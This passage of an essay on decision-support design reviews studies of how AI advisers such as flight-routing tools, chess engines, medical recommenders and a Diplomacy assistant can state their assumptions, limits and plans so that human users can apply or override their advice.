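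The incomplete list did not lower the average quality of people's answers. Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list may be less dangerous than a single risky recommendation, like the route between the storms. This seems reasonable, since people can add to a list, and many did better than Weasel in that scenario.

### Right advice for a different situation

The flight tool had the correct position of the aircraft, but a system can also give sound advice for a situation the user isn't in. In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) studied first-time users of a large photocopier with a computerized help system. The system asked what they wanted to copy, selected a procedure and displayed the instructions a few at a time, moving on when the machine's sensors detected the expected result. The sensors could detect paper in the document tray, but not the two additional pages the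 user was holding.

Two users wanted four copies of a multi-page document. They loaded only the first page, because people copied one page at a time on older machines. The screen displayed an instruction to load all the pages, but the users showed no sign of having read it. The sensors registered a document, the screen displayed an instruction to press Start, and the machine made four copies of page one.

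The screen then showed that the copies were ready. One of the users took this to mean that all was well, and replaced the first page with the second. The system's procedure now required an empty tray, so the screen displayed an instruction to remove the original. She thought she already had, because she had taken out page one. She waited for the machine to copy page two, but it would not continue until she emptied the tray.

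Suchman calls this a garden path. Neither the user nor the system detects the mistake when it happens, and by the time something is obviously wrong, the cause is hard to trace. She also describes false alarms, in which the user sees a problem where there is none. Two people who wanted five copies of a bound document got one and concluded that something had gone wrong, but the machine needed a loose master copy before it could make the five. The screen showed nothing to reassure them because the system had detected no fault.

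In both cases, the system's assumptions about the job differed from the user's, and the messages on the screen were consistent with either. The message that the copies were ready was true whether the job was one page or three. "Your 1-page document is ready: 4 copies" would have given the user a chance to notice the difference. Suchman accepts that designers could add a check for this particular mistake, but some mismatches are harder to detect.

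Often only the user can tell when the advice doesn't apply. A technician who just supplies the readings that an expert system prompts for is unlikely to realize that the system is testing for the wrong fault.

### Writing a limit that people can use

"This system can make mistakes" is true, but it doesn't help a user decide whether this recommendation is one of them. A usable limit names something the user can check and explains what to do if it turns out differently. These invented examples show the difference:

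| Too vague to use | Usable |
|---|---|
| Forecasts may be inaccurate. | This route passes between two storms and assumes that neither will grow. If one might, compare the western route. |
| Make sure you have loaded your document. | You have loaded 1 page. Add any others before you press Start. |
| The program may not have the full position. | Knight to c7 wins a rook only if no black piece guards c7. |
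| Use your clinical judgement. | This dose assumes normal kidney function. Check the latest blood test, and halve the dose if function is below the stated level. |

A limit can be useful without the reasons behind it. The doctor in the last example doesn't need to know how the kidneys clear the drug. But the causal explanation is better for a case the limit doesn't mention, as it was for deciding when to break the tetracycline rule.

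Reporting a system's confidence is no substitute for stating its assumptions. The flight tool could have correctly reported 95% confidence that its route avoided the forecast storms, but the forecast itself was in doubt, and the calculation didn't account for that.

### The probability at which the advice reverses

Some limits are numbers that we can find with a simple calculation. Suppose a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient who has a disease with probability p. Let B be the benefit of treating a sick patient, compared with leaving them untreated, and let C be the harm of treating a healthy patient, measured on the same scale as B.

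1. The expected benefit of treatment is p × B, because only a sick patient gains from it.
2. The expected harm is (1 − p) × C, because this is the cost if the patient turns out to be healthy.
3. Treatment is worthwhile if pB > (1 − p)C.
4. Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C.
5. Dividing by B + C gives p > C/(B + C).

The doctor should therefore treat when the probability of disease exceeds C/(B + C). If B is 3 and C is 1, this threshold is 0.25. If 25 of 100 patients are sick, treating all 100 gives 25 × 3 = 75 units of benefit and 75 × 1 = 75 units of harm, so treating and not treating are equally good.

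Suppose a program estimates that a patient has a 40% chance of the disease and recommends treatment. The doctor can't work out which new facts would matter from the recommendation alone, but can if the program also shows that it recommends treatment because 40% is above the threshold of 25%.

Suppose a test comes back negative for 20% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones. Of 100 patients like this one, 40 are sick and 60 are healthy, so 8 sick and 54 healthy patients will test negative. The chance of disease after a negative result is 8/62, or about 13%. That is below the threshold, so a negative result reverses the advice.

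Other news would not change the advice. Suppose the patient has no fever, which is true of 60% of sick patients and 90% of healthy ones. Then 24 sick patients and 54 healthy ones have no fever, so the chance of disease is 24/78, or about 31%, and the doctor should still treat. A doctor who knew only that fever is a sign of the disease might have decided against treatment.

The advice can also reverse when the chance of disease stays the same. If this patient has a condition that makes the drug three times as harmful, C rises from 1 to 3 and the threshold becomes 3/6, or 50%, so the patient's 40% is too low. At 40%, the two choices are equally good when C is 2, so the program could show the doctor that its recommendation holds unless the drug is at least twice as harmful to this patient as usual.

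The formula assumes that the only choices are treating now and not treating at all, although the doctor could often wait a day or order a test first. It also needs values for B and C, and people may reasonably disagree about them.

The pilots in Layton and colleagues' fourth case may have disagreed because they weighed the same risk differently. Passing north of a storm on the route saved three minutes and about 2% of the fuel, but the storm was moving slowly north. Seventeen pilots went north, ten went south and three stayed on the original route at a higher altitude. If a pilot thinks meeting the storm would be 50 times as bad as the saving is good, that pilot should go north only if the chance of meeting it is below 2%. For a pilot who thinks it only 10 times as bad, the limit is 10%. If the chance is 5%, the second pilot should go north and the first should not, even if they agree completely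 about the weather. Layton and colleagues could not tell whether the pilots differed in their values, their training or their understanding of storms. A tool that stated the limit would let pilots apply their own judgement of the risk, which a bare recommendation to go north does not.

### Showing people the conditions the system worked from

A system can show people the conditions that affect its advice instead of stating a limit. *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (Srivastava and Feigh, 2024) compared this approach with explanations of the system's decision. Each of the 180 participants played a spacecraft commander orbiting Mars who had to decide whether to let a probe land. For each of ten missions, they studied six charts of the planned descent, made a first decision, saw the AI's recommendation, and then made a final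 decision. The AI was right 60% of the time and failed in particular kinds of weather.

One group saw only the charts and the recommendation. A second group began each mission with three screens of task context that the AI also used: the weather, the GPS information and the expected angle of entry. They judged whether conditions were safe enough to land, then saw the AI's assessment of the conditions, which was always correct. A third group got no context, but the recommendation came with a one-sentence explanation citing two or three of the charts. When the recommendation was wrong, these charts were ambiguous or contradicted it, so an attentive reader could catch the mistake. A fourth group got both the context and the explanation.

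People who saw only the charts and the recommendation made the right final decision about 70% of the time. The other three groups were right about 80% of the time, with no significant difference between them. Context therefore worked about as well as explanations, and it is easier to provide because designers can show a system's inputs without working out how it reached its output.

Srivastava and Feigh also conclude that context made people less likely to over-rely on the AI. People who got only the explanation changed their decision to match the AI's slightly more often than people who saw the context. But the statistical test compared all four groups at once, so it does not establish a difference between those two groups. The data for the context group and the group with neither context nor an explanation came from earlier experiments, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

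Their most interesting conclusion is that people who saw the context could better identify the conditions in which the AI failed. The results include no measure of this, so the comparison with explanations remains untested, but Srivastava and Feigh report that context helped people identify these conditions in one of their earlier experiments. This is plausible, because the AI failed in certain weather. People without the context never saw the weather, so they might have noticed that the AI was often wrong but could not have learned that, for example, dust was the reason.

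That also shows that for people to learn a system's limits, it has to display the conditions that its mistakes vary with. The six charts described the planned descent in detail, but the failures varied with the weather, which the charts didn't show. However carefully people study a system's output, they can't connect its mistakes to a condition they have no information about.

### Nobody can list every assumption

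A common objection to stating assumptions is that the list never ends. Suchman draws on studies of how people follow instructions, which found that no set of instructions is ever complete. The reader always has to connect the words to real objects and actions, and adding more words leaves more to connect. In one of these studies, children took turns at a science experiment with two equivalent pans of water. After one child failed with the first pan and another succeeded with the second, the class decided that the second was lucky, and eventually nobody would use the first. A teacher probably wouldn't have thought to write down that the choice of pan didn't matter.

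Layton and colleagues also point out that designers can't warn users about situations the designers don't know of, because if they knew of them, they could design for them. Even in their own study, Layton and colleagues predicted that pilots who got automatic proposals would think less about the uncertainty of forecasts, but did not realize before the experiment that this would affect the first case.

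The objection rules out a complete list, but an incomplete one can still be useful. Designers know about some of a system's faults because they chose to simplify the problem when they lacked the resources or knowledge to do better. The people who built the flight tool knew that it treated forecasts as fact, and they could have said so in one sentence beside the eastern route.

A system cannot list everything it leaves out, but it can list what it took into account, which can help in situations that nobody foresaw. Suppose the flight tool displayed "Based on: aircraft position, winds, turbulence, rain, fuel." A pilot with a seriously ill passenger would see that the tool had not taken into account how soon each route would get the passenger to a hospital, even if its designers had never thought of that. The chess player could see that the bishop was missing from the position the program had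 used. Users still have to know enough to notice a gap, so this will help experts more than novices.

Even a finite list of assumptions can be too long to read. The photocopier users apparently missed a single line telling them to load every page. The assumptions most worth stating are those that fail fairly often, that the user can check, and that would change the recommendation if they were false. The threshold calculation helps identify which assumptions would change the recommendation. If the advice to treat would hold even if the drug were five times as harmful as usual, the doctor doesn't need a warning about a condition that doubles the harm.

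Stating assumptions only when they are needed can also keep the list short. Suchman describes a study in which people taught others to assemble a toy water pump. Those who taught face to face began with brief descriptions and watched to see whether the learner needed more. Those who had to give all their instructions in advance tended to explain too much, apparently to cover every problem that might arise. Layton and colleagues similarly suggest that the flight tool could warn the pilot only when a route comes too close to a developing storm.

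Users may take the absence of such warnings as a sign that nothing is wrong. When the photocopier displayed a new instruction, users assumed they had done the last step correctly. Similarly, a pilot who is used to storm warnings could assume that a route with no warning is safe, even when it has a danger that the designers never considered.

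## Explaining what to do next

A recommendation can be right, with all its assumptions true, and still turn out badly because the user doesn't know what to do next. An adviser can help by planning more than one step ahead. "Give fluids" is a single action. "Give fluids now and start a vasopressor in two hours" is a planned sequence, in which the second step is already fixed. "Give fluids now, and in two hours start a vasopressor if the blood pressure is still low" is a small policy, because the second step depends on what has happened by then.

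Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, define a policy as a map from the possible states of the world to actions. A fixed sequence of actions works just as well if the user can predict every state, as in a recipe. Nobody can predict exactly how a sick patient will respond or what a chess opponent will play, but a complete policy soon becomes too long to read. If an opponent has three sensible replies to every move, a sequence covering four of the player's own moves contains four instructions, while a policy contains 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40. A policy covering ten moves contains 29,524 instructions.

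The sepsis program described earlier had a policy covering all 750 of its patient states, but clinicians saw only what to do in the next four hours. That works as long as they can consult the program again. Otherwise, someone has to choose which parts of the policy the user most needs to know.

### What the principal variation tells a player

A chess engine usually displays a score and a continuation, the sequence of moves it expects to follow. Chess programs call the main one the principal variation, and it consists of the best moves the engine can find for both sides. In the earlier example of the knight fork, it might be:

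1. White's knight goes to c7, and Black's king goes to d7.
2. The knight takes the rook on a8, and Black's king goes to c6, where it guards both of the knight's exits.
3. White's king goes to f1, on its way towards the pawns.

This shows the player both what the first move gains and how Black can best respond.

Suppose Black's first move is worse than the engine expected, and the king goes to d8. White takes the rook, and Black's king goes to c8. White then follows the remembered line and moves the king to f1, when the knight could have escaped to b6. Black's king goes to b7, where it attacks the knight and guards both exits. White loses the knight and gains nothing from Black's weaker first move.

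The line failed because each move is a reply to the one before. Moving the king to f1 was right only if the knight couldn't be saved, and a list of moves doesn't include that reason. If the explanation had been "You can't save the knight, so use the time to bring your king up," White could have noticed that this time the knight could be saved.

### Lines that players cannot follow

Even if the opponent plays as expected, the player may not find the right moves without help. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, estimated how often engine lines are too hard for players of different strengths. He starts with the gap, Δ, between the engine's scores for the best and second-best moves. Engines measure this in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A player's skill is a number, Δ₀, which is smaller for players who can detect smaller differences. The chance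 of finding the best move is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀)).

Multiplying these chances along a line gives the chance of finding every move in it, including the opponent's. Barthelemy converts the result into an entropy by taking its negative base-2 logarithm. A move with a 50% chance of being found adds one bit, and a move that the player is sure to find adds nothing.

The formula gives these results for an invented line of eight half-moves (four by each side), with a gap of 50 centipawns every time and Barthelemy's values of Δ₀.

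| Player | Δ₀ | Finds one best move | Finds all eight | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 100 | 62% | 2% | 5.5 bits |
| Intermediate | 50 | 73% | 8% | 3.6 bits |
| Expert | 10 | 99% | 95% | 0.1 bits |

Barthelemy applied this to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. He treated four bits, equivalent to 16 equally likely outcomes, as about the limit of what people can manage. The average for beginners was between six and seven bits throughout the game. Lines above the limit were common for beginners and intermediate players even when one side was ahead by several pawns. Experts mostly had trouble when the position was nearly equal. About 64% of the positions were within one pawn of equality.

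He concludes that engine scores often have little practical value for non-experts, since the advantage exists only for someone who can play the moves. That seems right as a warning, but no players took part. The measure is also hard to interpret, because a small gap between the best and second-best moves makes the best move hard to identify but also means that the second-best is nearly as good. A beginner in a quiet position with five decent moves will probably depart from the engine's line at once and lose very little. High entropy therefore shows that a player won't reproduce the line, but not that the player will do badly.

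An engine could still use the gap between the best and second-best options at each move to select what to explain. If the second-best move is almost as good, the engine can leave the choice to the player. If the second-best move loses a rook, the player needs to know that before starting the line.

### A chess model that gives a move, a line and prose

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) presents QUEEN, a model that explains its recommendations in words. It joins a chess network from the Leela family of engines to a small language model. Each answer contains a recommended move, a principal variation (the sequence of moves the model expects to follow) and a written explanation. In one example, Black promotes a pawn to a queen, White's king takes the new queen, and Black's king takes a rook. A player who saw only the first move might well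 reject it because it gives away a queen.

To train QUEEN to look ahead, the researchers had it explain the positions after three promising moves. Another language model merged those explanations into one for the original position, including why the other moves were worse. The researchers trained QUEEN on the merged explanations and ran this process seven times. In principle, this suits a player who needs to know what to do after different moves, because the explanation draws on several lines of play.

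QUEEN's estimated rating is 2697, close to the 2730 of a median grandmaster on the chess site Lichess. Its full lines of play are less reliable than its first moves. Bhaskar and colleagues counted a move as a mistake if the chess engine Stockfish estimated that it reduced the expected win rate by ten percentage points or more. On 1,000 ordinary positions, QUEEN's first move avoided a mistake 97.1% of the time, but only 66.6% of its full lines were free of mistakes. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, the figures were 91.6% and 68.8%. Someone who has learned to trust QUEEN's first move would therefore be wrong to trust the rest of the line as much.

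The prose is weaker still. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI language model, graded it from 1 to 5, giving QUEEN 4.45 for fluency but 2.76 for conceptual coherence, which covers whether the text correctly names ideas like forks and pins and describes what each move is for. GPT-5.6-Sol's own explanations scored 3.61 for coherence, though it was grading itself. These errors matter most when the opponent departs from the line, because the player then has only the stated idea to go on.

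None of these tests involved people reading the explanations. The researchers measured playing strength in games against engines, checked the lines with Stockfish and had a language model judge the prose. Nobody has shown that reading QUEEN's explanation helps a club player play the next five moves better. The explanations also discuss an average of 30 half-moves each, nearly four times as many as there are in the lines that Barthelemy thought were too much for most players.

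### The value of a move depends on who continues

Engines score a move on the assumption that strong play will follow. Suppose a player has two options:

| | Wins with perfect play afterwards | Wins with this user's play afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Move A | 90% | 40% |
| Move B | 70% | 65% |

The engine should choose A if it will play the rest of the game, but if it gives advice only once and the person plays on alone, it should recommend B, which then wins 25 more games in every hundred than A.

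A good explanation might change the answer by improving the user's play. Let f be the fraction of the gap between the user's play and perfect play that the explanation closes. This gap is 50 percentage points for A and 5 for B.

1. After A, the user wins 40 + 50f percent of games.
2. After B, the user wins 65 + 5f percent.
3. A is better if 40 + 50f > 65 + 5f, which simplifies to 45f > 25.
4. So A is better if f is more than 5/9, or about 56%.

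If the explanation covers only A and the user plays the same way after B, A needs to rise from 40% to more than 65%. That would close just over half the gap, which is a large improvement to expect from a one-paragraph explanation.

But the explanation doesn't have to improve everything. Suppose the opponent has three replies to move A, and a perfect player would win 90% of games after any of them.

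| Reply to move A | How often | User wins | Cost of the user's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 20% | 0.5 × 70 = 35 points |
| Second | 40% | 55% | 0.4 × 35 = 14 points |
| Third | 10% | 80% | 0.1 × 10 = 1 point |

These losses add up to the 50-point gap between this user and perfect play. Explaining the third reply would help very little. Explaining the second would recover at most 14 of the 25 points needed to justify A, so it isn't enough. Explaining the first is enough if it raises the user's win rate after that reply from 20% to more than 70%. A system that can explain only one branch should choose the one where this user's mistakes lose the most points, which may not be the one in the principal variation.

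Estimating how the user will play is the hard part. A chess engine can simulate the rest of the game with a model of human players, though the estimate will sometimes be wrong. Showing both moves is also fairer than hiding the stronger one, A: "B is simpler. A is stronger, but only if you can answer a rook check on the back row." A user who wants to improve may prefer to try A even if they lose.

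### Engines that allow for a weaker partner

Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) observe in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* that chess players often copy an engine's move and then find that they can't follow it up. The researchers built "skill-compatible" engines, which choose moves a weaker player can continue from, and tested them in a form of team chess. Each side has a strong engine and a weak one, and a coin toss before every move decides which of them plays it. The two can't consult, so the strong engine has to leave positions that its partner can handle.

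The weak partner was Maia, an engine that imitates human players, here ones stronger than only about 20% of those on Lichess. The strong engine to beat was a small version of Leela, which still plays far better than people. One of the new engines simulated the next two half-moves for every combination of who might play them, then chose the move with the best average result. This is the same calculation as for A and B. If a single coin toss decided who played the rest of the game, A would win 65% of the time on average and B 67.5%, so B would be better.

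This engine and its partner scored 66.5% against Leela and an identical partner, counting draws as half a win. Playing alone in ordinary chess, it scored only 14% against Leela. Another engine, which searched ahead using only Maia's judgement, scored about 0.5% against Leela in ordinary chess, but its team still beat Leela's. A weaker engine can therefore be more useful to a weak partner than a stronger engine is.

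Hamade and colleagues also measured how much each move reduced the chance of winning. The 66.5% engine gave up an average of 1.37 percentage points per move, compared with Leela's 1.16. Its partner gave up 3.37, while Leela's partner gave up 4.21. Some of that difference came from setting traps for the weak player on the other team, which wouldn't help someone facing a strong opponent. But the 66.5% engine also helped its own partner directly, reducing the partner's loss on the next move by 1.88 points when the opposing strong engine moved in between, compared with 0.12 for Leela.

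The approach also worked in a second game, where the strong partner names a type of piece and the weak one decides how to move it. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he plays this game with a weaker partner, he often names a piece that suits the partner better than the best one would.

Hamade and colleagues tested their engines only with programs as partners. The closest to real people were 23 models, each trained to imitate one Lichess player. An engine that adjusted only for the player's approximate rating scored a median of 53.3% with these partners, a much smaller gain than 66.5%, and did clearly better than Leela with 18 of the 23. Engines built for a stronger version of Maia also worked with the weaker one, but those built for the weaker version did not always work with the stronger one. This suggests that an adviser unsure of the user's level should guess high. Style also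 mattered, since engines trained with Maia lost when their partner was a version of Stockfish weakened to the same level.

Skill-compatible chess engines change the recommended move rather than explain it. Hamade and colleagues define an action as interpretable if a weaker player can find an effective way to follow it up. This is a sensible measure, and researchers could also use it to test explanations by comparing how well people follow up a recommendation with and without one. But a player who always receives the replacement move will never find out how to follow up the original.

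### When people follow only some of the advice

The calculation for A and B assumed that one party played the rest of the game. In practice, people follow some recommendations and ignore others. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet represent this with an adherence level, θ, between 0 and 1. At each step, the person follows the recommended policy with probability θ and otherwise does what they would have done anyway.

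Researchers have proved that even rare departures from an AI's advice can make the results arbitrarily bad, worse than if people had followed all of the advice or received none. Suppose a new treatment plan has five steps, and it succeeds for every patient if the doctor follows all five but fails if the doctor misses any. The usual treatment succeeds for 70% of patients. A doctor who follows each step 90% of the time completes the plan for only 0.9⁵, or 59%, of patients, so the usual treatment would be better. The new plan is better only if the doctor follows each step more than about 93% of the time.

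Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's remedy is to calculate which recommendation works best given how often people actually follow advice. Another remedy is to explain the recommendation. If doctors know that skipping the third step makes the others useless, they may follow that step more reliably or decide not to start.

### What a few unexplained moves are worth

Some advice helps even when the user does not know what comes next. In *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, Keren (2026) measured how much a player gains from secretly receiving a few moves from a strong engine. Both players were engines of equal, limited strength. A win counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5.

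| Moves supplied | Average score, well-chosen moments | Average score, random moments |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.57 |

One move at the right moment raised the score more than five given at random, which raised it only to 0.585. In the simplest method for choosing the moment, the helper compared its own move with the moves the weaker player would probably make, and stepped in only when the difference was large. This worked substantially better once Keren had adjusted the strong engine's estimates to match how games had actually ended, so that they took account of who would play the rest of the game.

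The result fits Hamade and colleagues' findings if the well-chosen moments were mostly ones where the weaker player was about to make a serious mistake. Almost any sound move helps then, even if the player follows it up imperfectly. At other times, the engine's move was probably a slight improvement that the player's later errors wiped out. Keren's players were also programs, and a weakened engine doesn't make the same mistakes as a person.

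*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that combines this idea with an estimate of how likely the person is to follow its advice. The system can withhold advice, so that it gives it only at critical moments.

### Picking up where the AI left off

In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI*, Luo, Caetano and colleagues (2026) gave 66 people Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides cars around a crowded grid to free a red one. A third of them worked alone. The others could have the AI make a few moves before they continued, either by pressing a button or by setting it to step in when they had been idle for a while. The AI always followed the shortest solution from the current position, but it didn't explain its moves.

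People with the AI wasted fewer moves, as expected when some of the moves were perfect, but they got no further through the puzzles overall than people working alone. Eight of the 44 people with AI help thought some of the AI's moves were random or pointless, and one suspected it of choosing wrong moves on purpose. Five stressed the need for explanations. One wanted the AI to comment on its moves "so you can pick up where it left off".

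A short explanation such as "I'm moving the blue truck down so that the yellow car can move left" might have been enough. But the experiment can't show whether explanations would have helped, because no group received them. It also doesn't prove that people failed to follow up the AI's moves, because help left them less time for the rest of the puzzle. Each AI move cost five cents of the player's budget, and every second cost another cent.

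An adviser that stays for the whole game avoids the handover, but the next step it suggests may be part of a different plan from the user's. *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy* (Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues, 2024) tested PHOLUS, an adviser for *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players negotiate and then reveal their moves simultaneously. PHOLUS suggested moves and messages generated by Cicero, an AI that plays the game at a superhuman level, and updated its advice whenever the player sent a message. Forty-one people, including some complete beginners, played twelve games, and on each turn each player was randomly assigned to get moves, messages, both or neither.

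Novices accepted 32.6% of the suggested moves and experienced players 6.4%, and both groups accepted few of the suggested messages. Even so, players did best on turns when they had both move and message advice, and novices with both could compete with experienced players. In five games where novices had both, a novice was eliminated early in only one. Gu and colleagues conclude that reading advice can help people who don't follow it. The effects were small, though. In their model, having no advice was associated with a loss of about 0.05 points per turn, and receiving message advice alone was also associated with worse results.

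PHOLUS could not work from a player's broader intentions, such as allying with Germany against Austria. A player who wanted an alliance sometimes got advice to attack the intended ally. In one game, the player controlling Italy had captured Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it. PHOLUS suggested an evasive reply to Russia's complaint. The player ignored the suggestion, asked Turkey for military support, and kept Warsaw. If PHOLUS had stated the plans behind its suggestions, players could at least have seen when those plans differed from their own.

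### Giving the purpose instead of the whole plan

Armies have long had to instruct people who will be out of contact when events depart from the plan. They use commander's intent, a short statement that Modern War Institute's *The Commander's Path to Victory* describes as the simplest possible story of what must be done and why. Stating the reason takes only a few words, and it helps subordinates in situations the order didn't anticipate. For example, if soldiers are told to take a hill to provide cover for the unit below and they can't reach it, they can look for another place to provide cover from.

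Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, argue that statements of intent are necessary because the situation has often changed by the time someone carries out a plan. They cite a field study of technicians using an expert system, in which solving the problem correctly meant departing from the prepared plan in 78% of cases. Studies of nuclear power plants found that when events didn't go as planned, operators' errors came either from following rules that no longer applied or from improvising without knowing enough to do it well.

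Shattuck and Woods ran an exercise with four US Army battalions to see whether stated intent prevents such errors. Each battalion commander wrote a plan that included a statement of intent, and four company commanders prepared their own orders from the plan. The researchers then gave everyone two reports of unexpected events. In one, the company could no longer carry out its mission but could still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, it had succeeded more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commander said what he would want each company to do, and the company commanders, without hearing his answers, thought aloud about what they would do.

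The battalion commanders judged that the responses matched their intent in 17 of the 32 cases. Shattuck and Woods thought this count was too generous. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the right answer by luck. In three more, the response was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was thinking along the right lines. That left 11 matches, or 34%.

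Officers whose decisions matched their commander's intent began by working out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the statement of intent and considered how to coordinate with neighbouring units. Those who failed to match it generally didn't mention the intent. Some stuck to their original mission even when events nearby threatened the whole operation, and a few wouldn't act without more information. One ordered a move that his company didn't have time to complete, a mistake that knowing the purpose would not have prevented.

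The exercise provides only limited evidence about stated purposes. Every officer had a statement of intent, so we can't tell how they would have done without one. The officers who consulted it may also have been better at the job in other ways. The measure of success was agreement with the battalion commander, who could have been wrong. The exercise does show that people given a purpose don't always use it when the plan fails, even in an organisation that trains them to.

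In an article for Military Review (2000), Shattuck argues that commanders should tell subordinates not only what to do and why but also, when there is time, how they reached the decision, so that subordinates learn to think in similar ways. He also warns against leaving people too much freedom. In Israel's 1956 Sinai campaign, Moshe Dayan gave his brigade commanders a target, a direction and a deadline, and told them not to ask for more resources. Nobody told them how their actions should fit together, and on one occasion a whole brigade stood watching while two others fought for an objective.

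A purpose can also include goals that conflict. The Modern War Institute gives the example of an order to take a hill without losing any soldiers. If the only way to take the hill is to risk lives, soldiers can't tell from the order which goal comes first, so the institute advises commanders to rank their priorities. Medical advice has the same problem. A doctor told to "give fluids to raise the blood pressure, and protect the lungs" won't know which to put first if the pressure is still low when the patient starts to struggle for breath. "Give fluids to raise the blood pressure, but stop if breathing gets worse" makes the priority clear. The doctor still has to know another way to raise the pressure, and a novice may need the adviser to name it.

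## Learning general patterns from chess and Go programs

Knowing the purpose of a plan helps someone carry it out. The chess player who reached almost the same position weeks later, with Black's rook on b8, needed to know something that applies across games. Chess and Go are good for studying how people learn such things from AI, because the programs play far better than any human and can rate every move, while professionals have to play without them.

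An engine's score and best move don't show a player what to look for in another position. In the original fork position, the engine recommends knight to c7 and gives White's advantage as a single number. That advantage could depend on any of 1,024 combinations of the ten pieces on the board. The fork would still have won the rook if Black's h-pawn had been on h6, but not if the rook had been on b8. A player who has seen only one position and one move can't tell which of these changes matters, and the principal variation helps only a little.

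More numbers from the engine don't teach people general patterns. For *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (2025), Kowalski, Winands and colleagues built a program that turns search statistics into sentences. One of its explanations for a move in Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row, is that the move has an estimated 54.91% chance of winning, and that 95 other moves have higher estimates but did worse on a second measure. This explains how the program chose the move, but it doesn't mention rows of stones, which players need in order to win. Kowalski and colleagues recognise that someone who watches a program to learn a game needs to know which features of the position mattered and how they generalise. Their method can handle over 1,400 games because it uses no knowledge specific to any of them, so it also has no names for the patterns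 in each game.

### Naming the tactic

The simplest remedy is to name the pattern for the player. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) tested this with puzzles about forks and pins. In a pin, a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it. The participants were online workers who were supposed to know the rules of chess. All of them read a page about the two tactics, then did up to ten practice puzzles and five test puzzles. Each puzzle required two correct moves, with a reply from the computer in between.

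When a participant made a wrong move in practice, the program recommended the right one. One group got only the recommendation. A second group also got a placebic explanation, a sentence that has the form of an explanation but adds no information, such as "This move is the most advantageous." A third group got an informative explanation, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn." The researchers wrote the explanations. Participants took the test without help.

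The score for each puzzle was 1 ÷ √(moves × seconds), so someone who solved a puzzle in two moves and 30 seconds scored 1/√60, or 0.129. The last column of the table converts each average test score into the time a solution without mistakes would have taken.

| Explanation in practice | Practice score | Test score | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.110 | 41 seconds |
| Placebic | 0.130 | 0.102 | 48 seconds |
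| Informative | 0.126 | 0.129 | 30 seconds |

On the test, people who had received informative explanations did significantly better than people who had received placebic ones, but not significantly better than people who had received none. The study is therefore good evidence that an informative sentence is better than an empty one, but weaker evidence that naming the tactic helps. The second comparison may have shown no significant difference because everyone had just read about forks and pins, so people who saw only the recommended move could often work out which tactic it used.

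The three groups did not differ significantly in how satisfied they were with the practice or the program, or in how well they thought it explained things. The placebic group had the highest scores in practice and the lowest in the test. A questionnaire or practice scores alone would therefore have shown no advantage for the informative explanations.

Shymanski and colleagues removed test attempts that were unfinished, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes. This left 208 of the 371 attempts, and those 208 came from 70 people. About 56% of the attempts remained in every group, so the filter did not obviously favour any group. But we can learn little from the scores about people who couldn't find the answer at all, and those people may have needed an explanation most. The test was also easier than a real game in one respect, since participants knew that every position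 contained a tactic.

Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, used an algorithm to turn a chess engine's evaluation into short reasons for its moves, which they called rationales. They compared these with two other forms of help in a study lasting several days, and found that the rationales significantly improved how well people played. However, the method needs an engine whose evaluation breaks down into factors that people understand. Many of the strongest engines now evaluate positions with neural networks, which don't come with such a breakdown.

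### Does the pattern hold in similar positions?

A language model can suggest a pattern for any move, but the pattern may have nothing to do with why the move is good. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, devised an automatic test for this. A motif, in their sense, is a feature that a position either has or lacks, written as a short computer program that answers yes or no. The test works as follows:

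1. Take a position from a master's game in which the best move keeps an advantage of about a pawn and another move doesn't.
2. Have the engine Stockfish continue the game in several ways after each move, and collect calm positions, with no check or obvious capture to deal with.
3. Return to a line that followed the better move, and replace a later move with a weaker one that loses the advantage. This gives nearby positions that look much like the good ones.
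4. Show a language model four positions that followed the better move and four that followed the worse one, and ask for a motif that separates them.
5. Try the motif on 24 new positions, eight of each kind. It should answer yes after the better move, no after the worse move, and no in the nearby positions where the advantage has been lost.

The motif's score is the lowest of its three accuracies. Press and Golubev illustrate why with the motif "Black has a pawn on d6." In their example, the better move is a pawn capture on d4 and the worse one is a queen capture on b5. There is a black pawn on d6 in the position shown after the better move, and none in those shown after the worse one. But the pawn is also there in a nearby position where the advantage has gone. If the same were true of all 24 new positions, the results would be:

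| New positions | Correct answer | Motif's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the better move | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| After the worse move | No | No | 100% |
| Nearby, with the advantage lost | No | Yes | 0% |

The motif's score of zero reflects its usefulness more fairly than its average accuracy of 67%, because a player who tried to get a pawn to d6 would have learned nothing about why the position was good. "White's knight is on c7" would be the same kind of mistake in the fork example, as the position with the rook on b8 shows.

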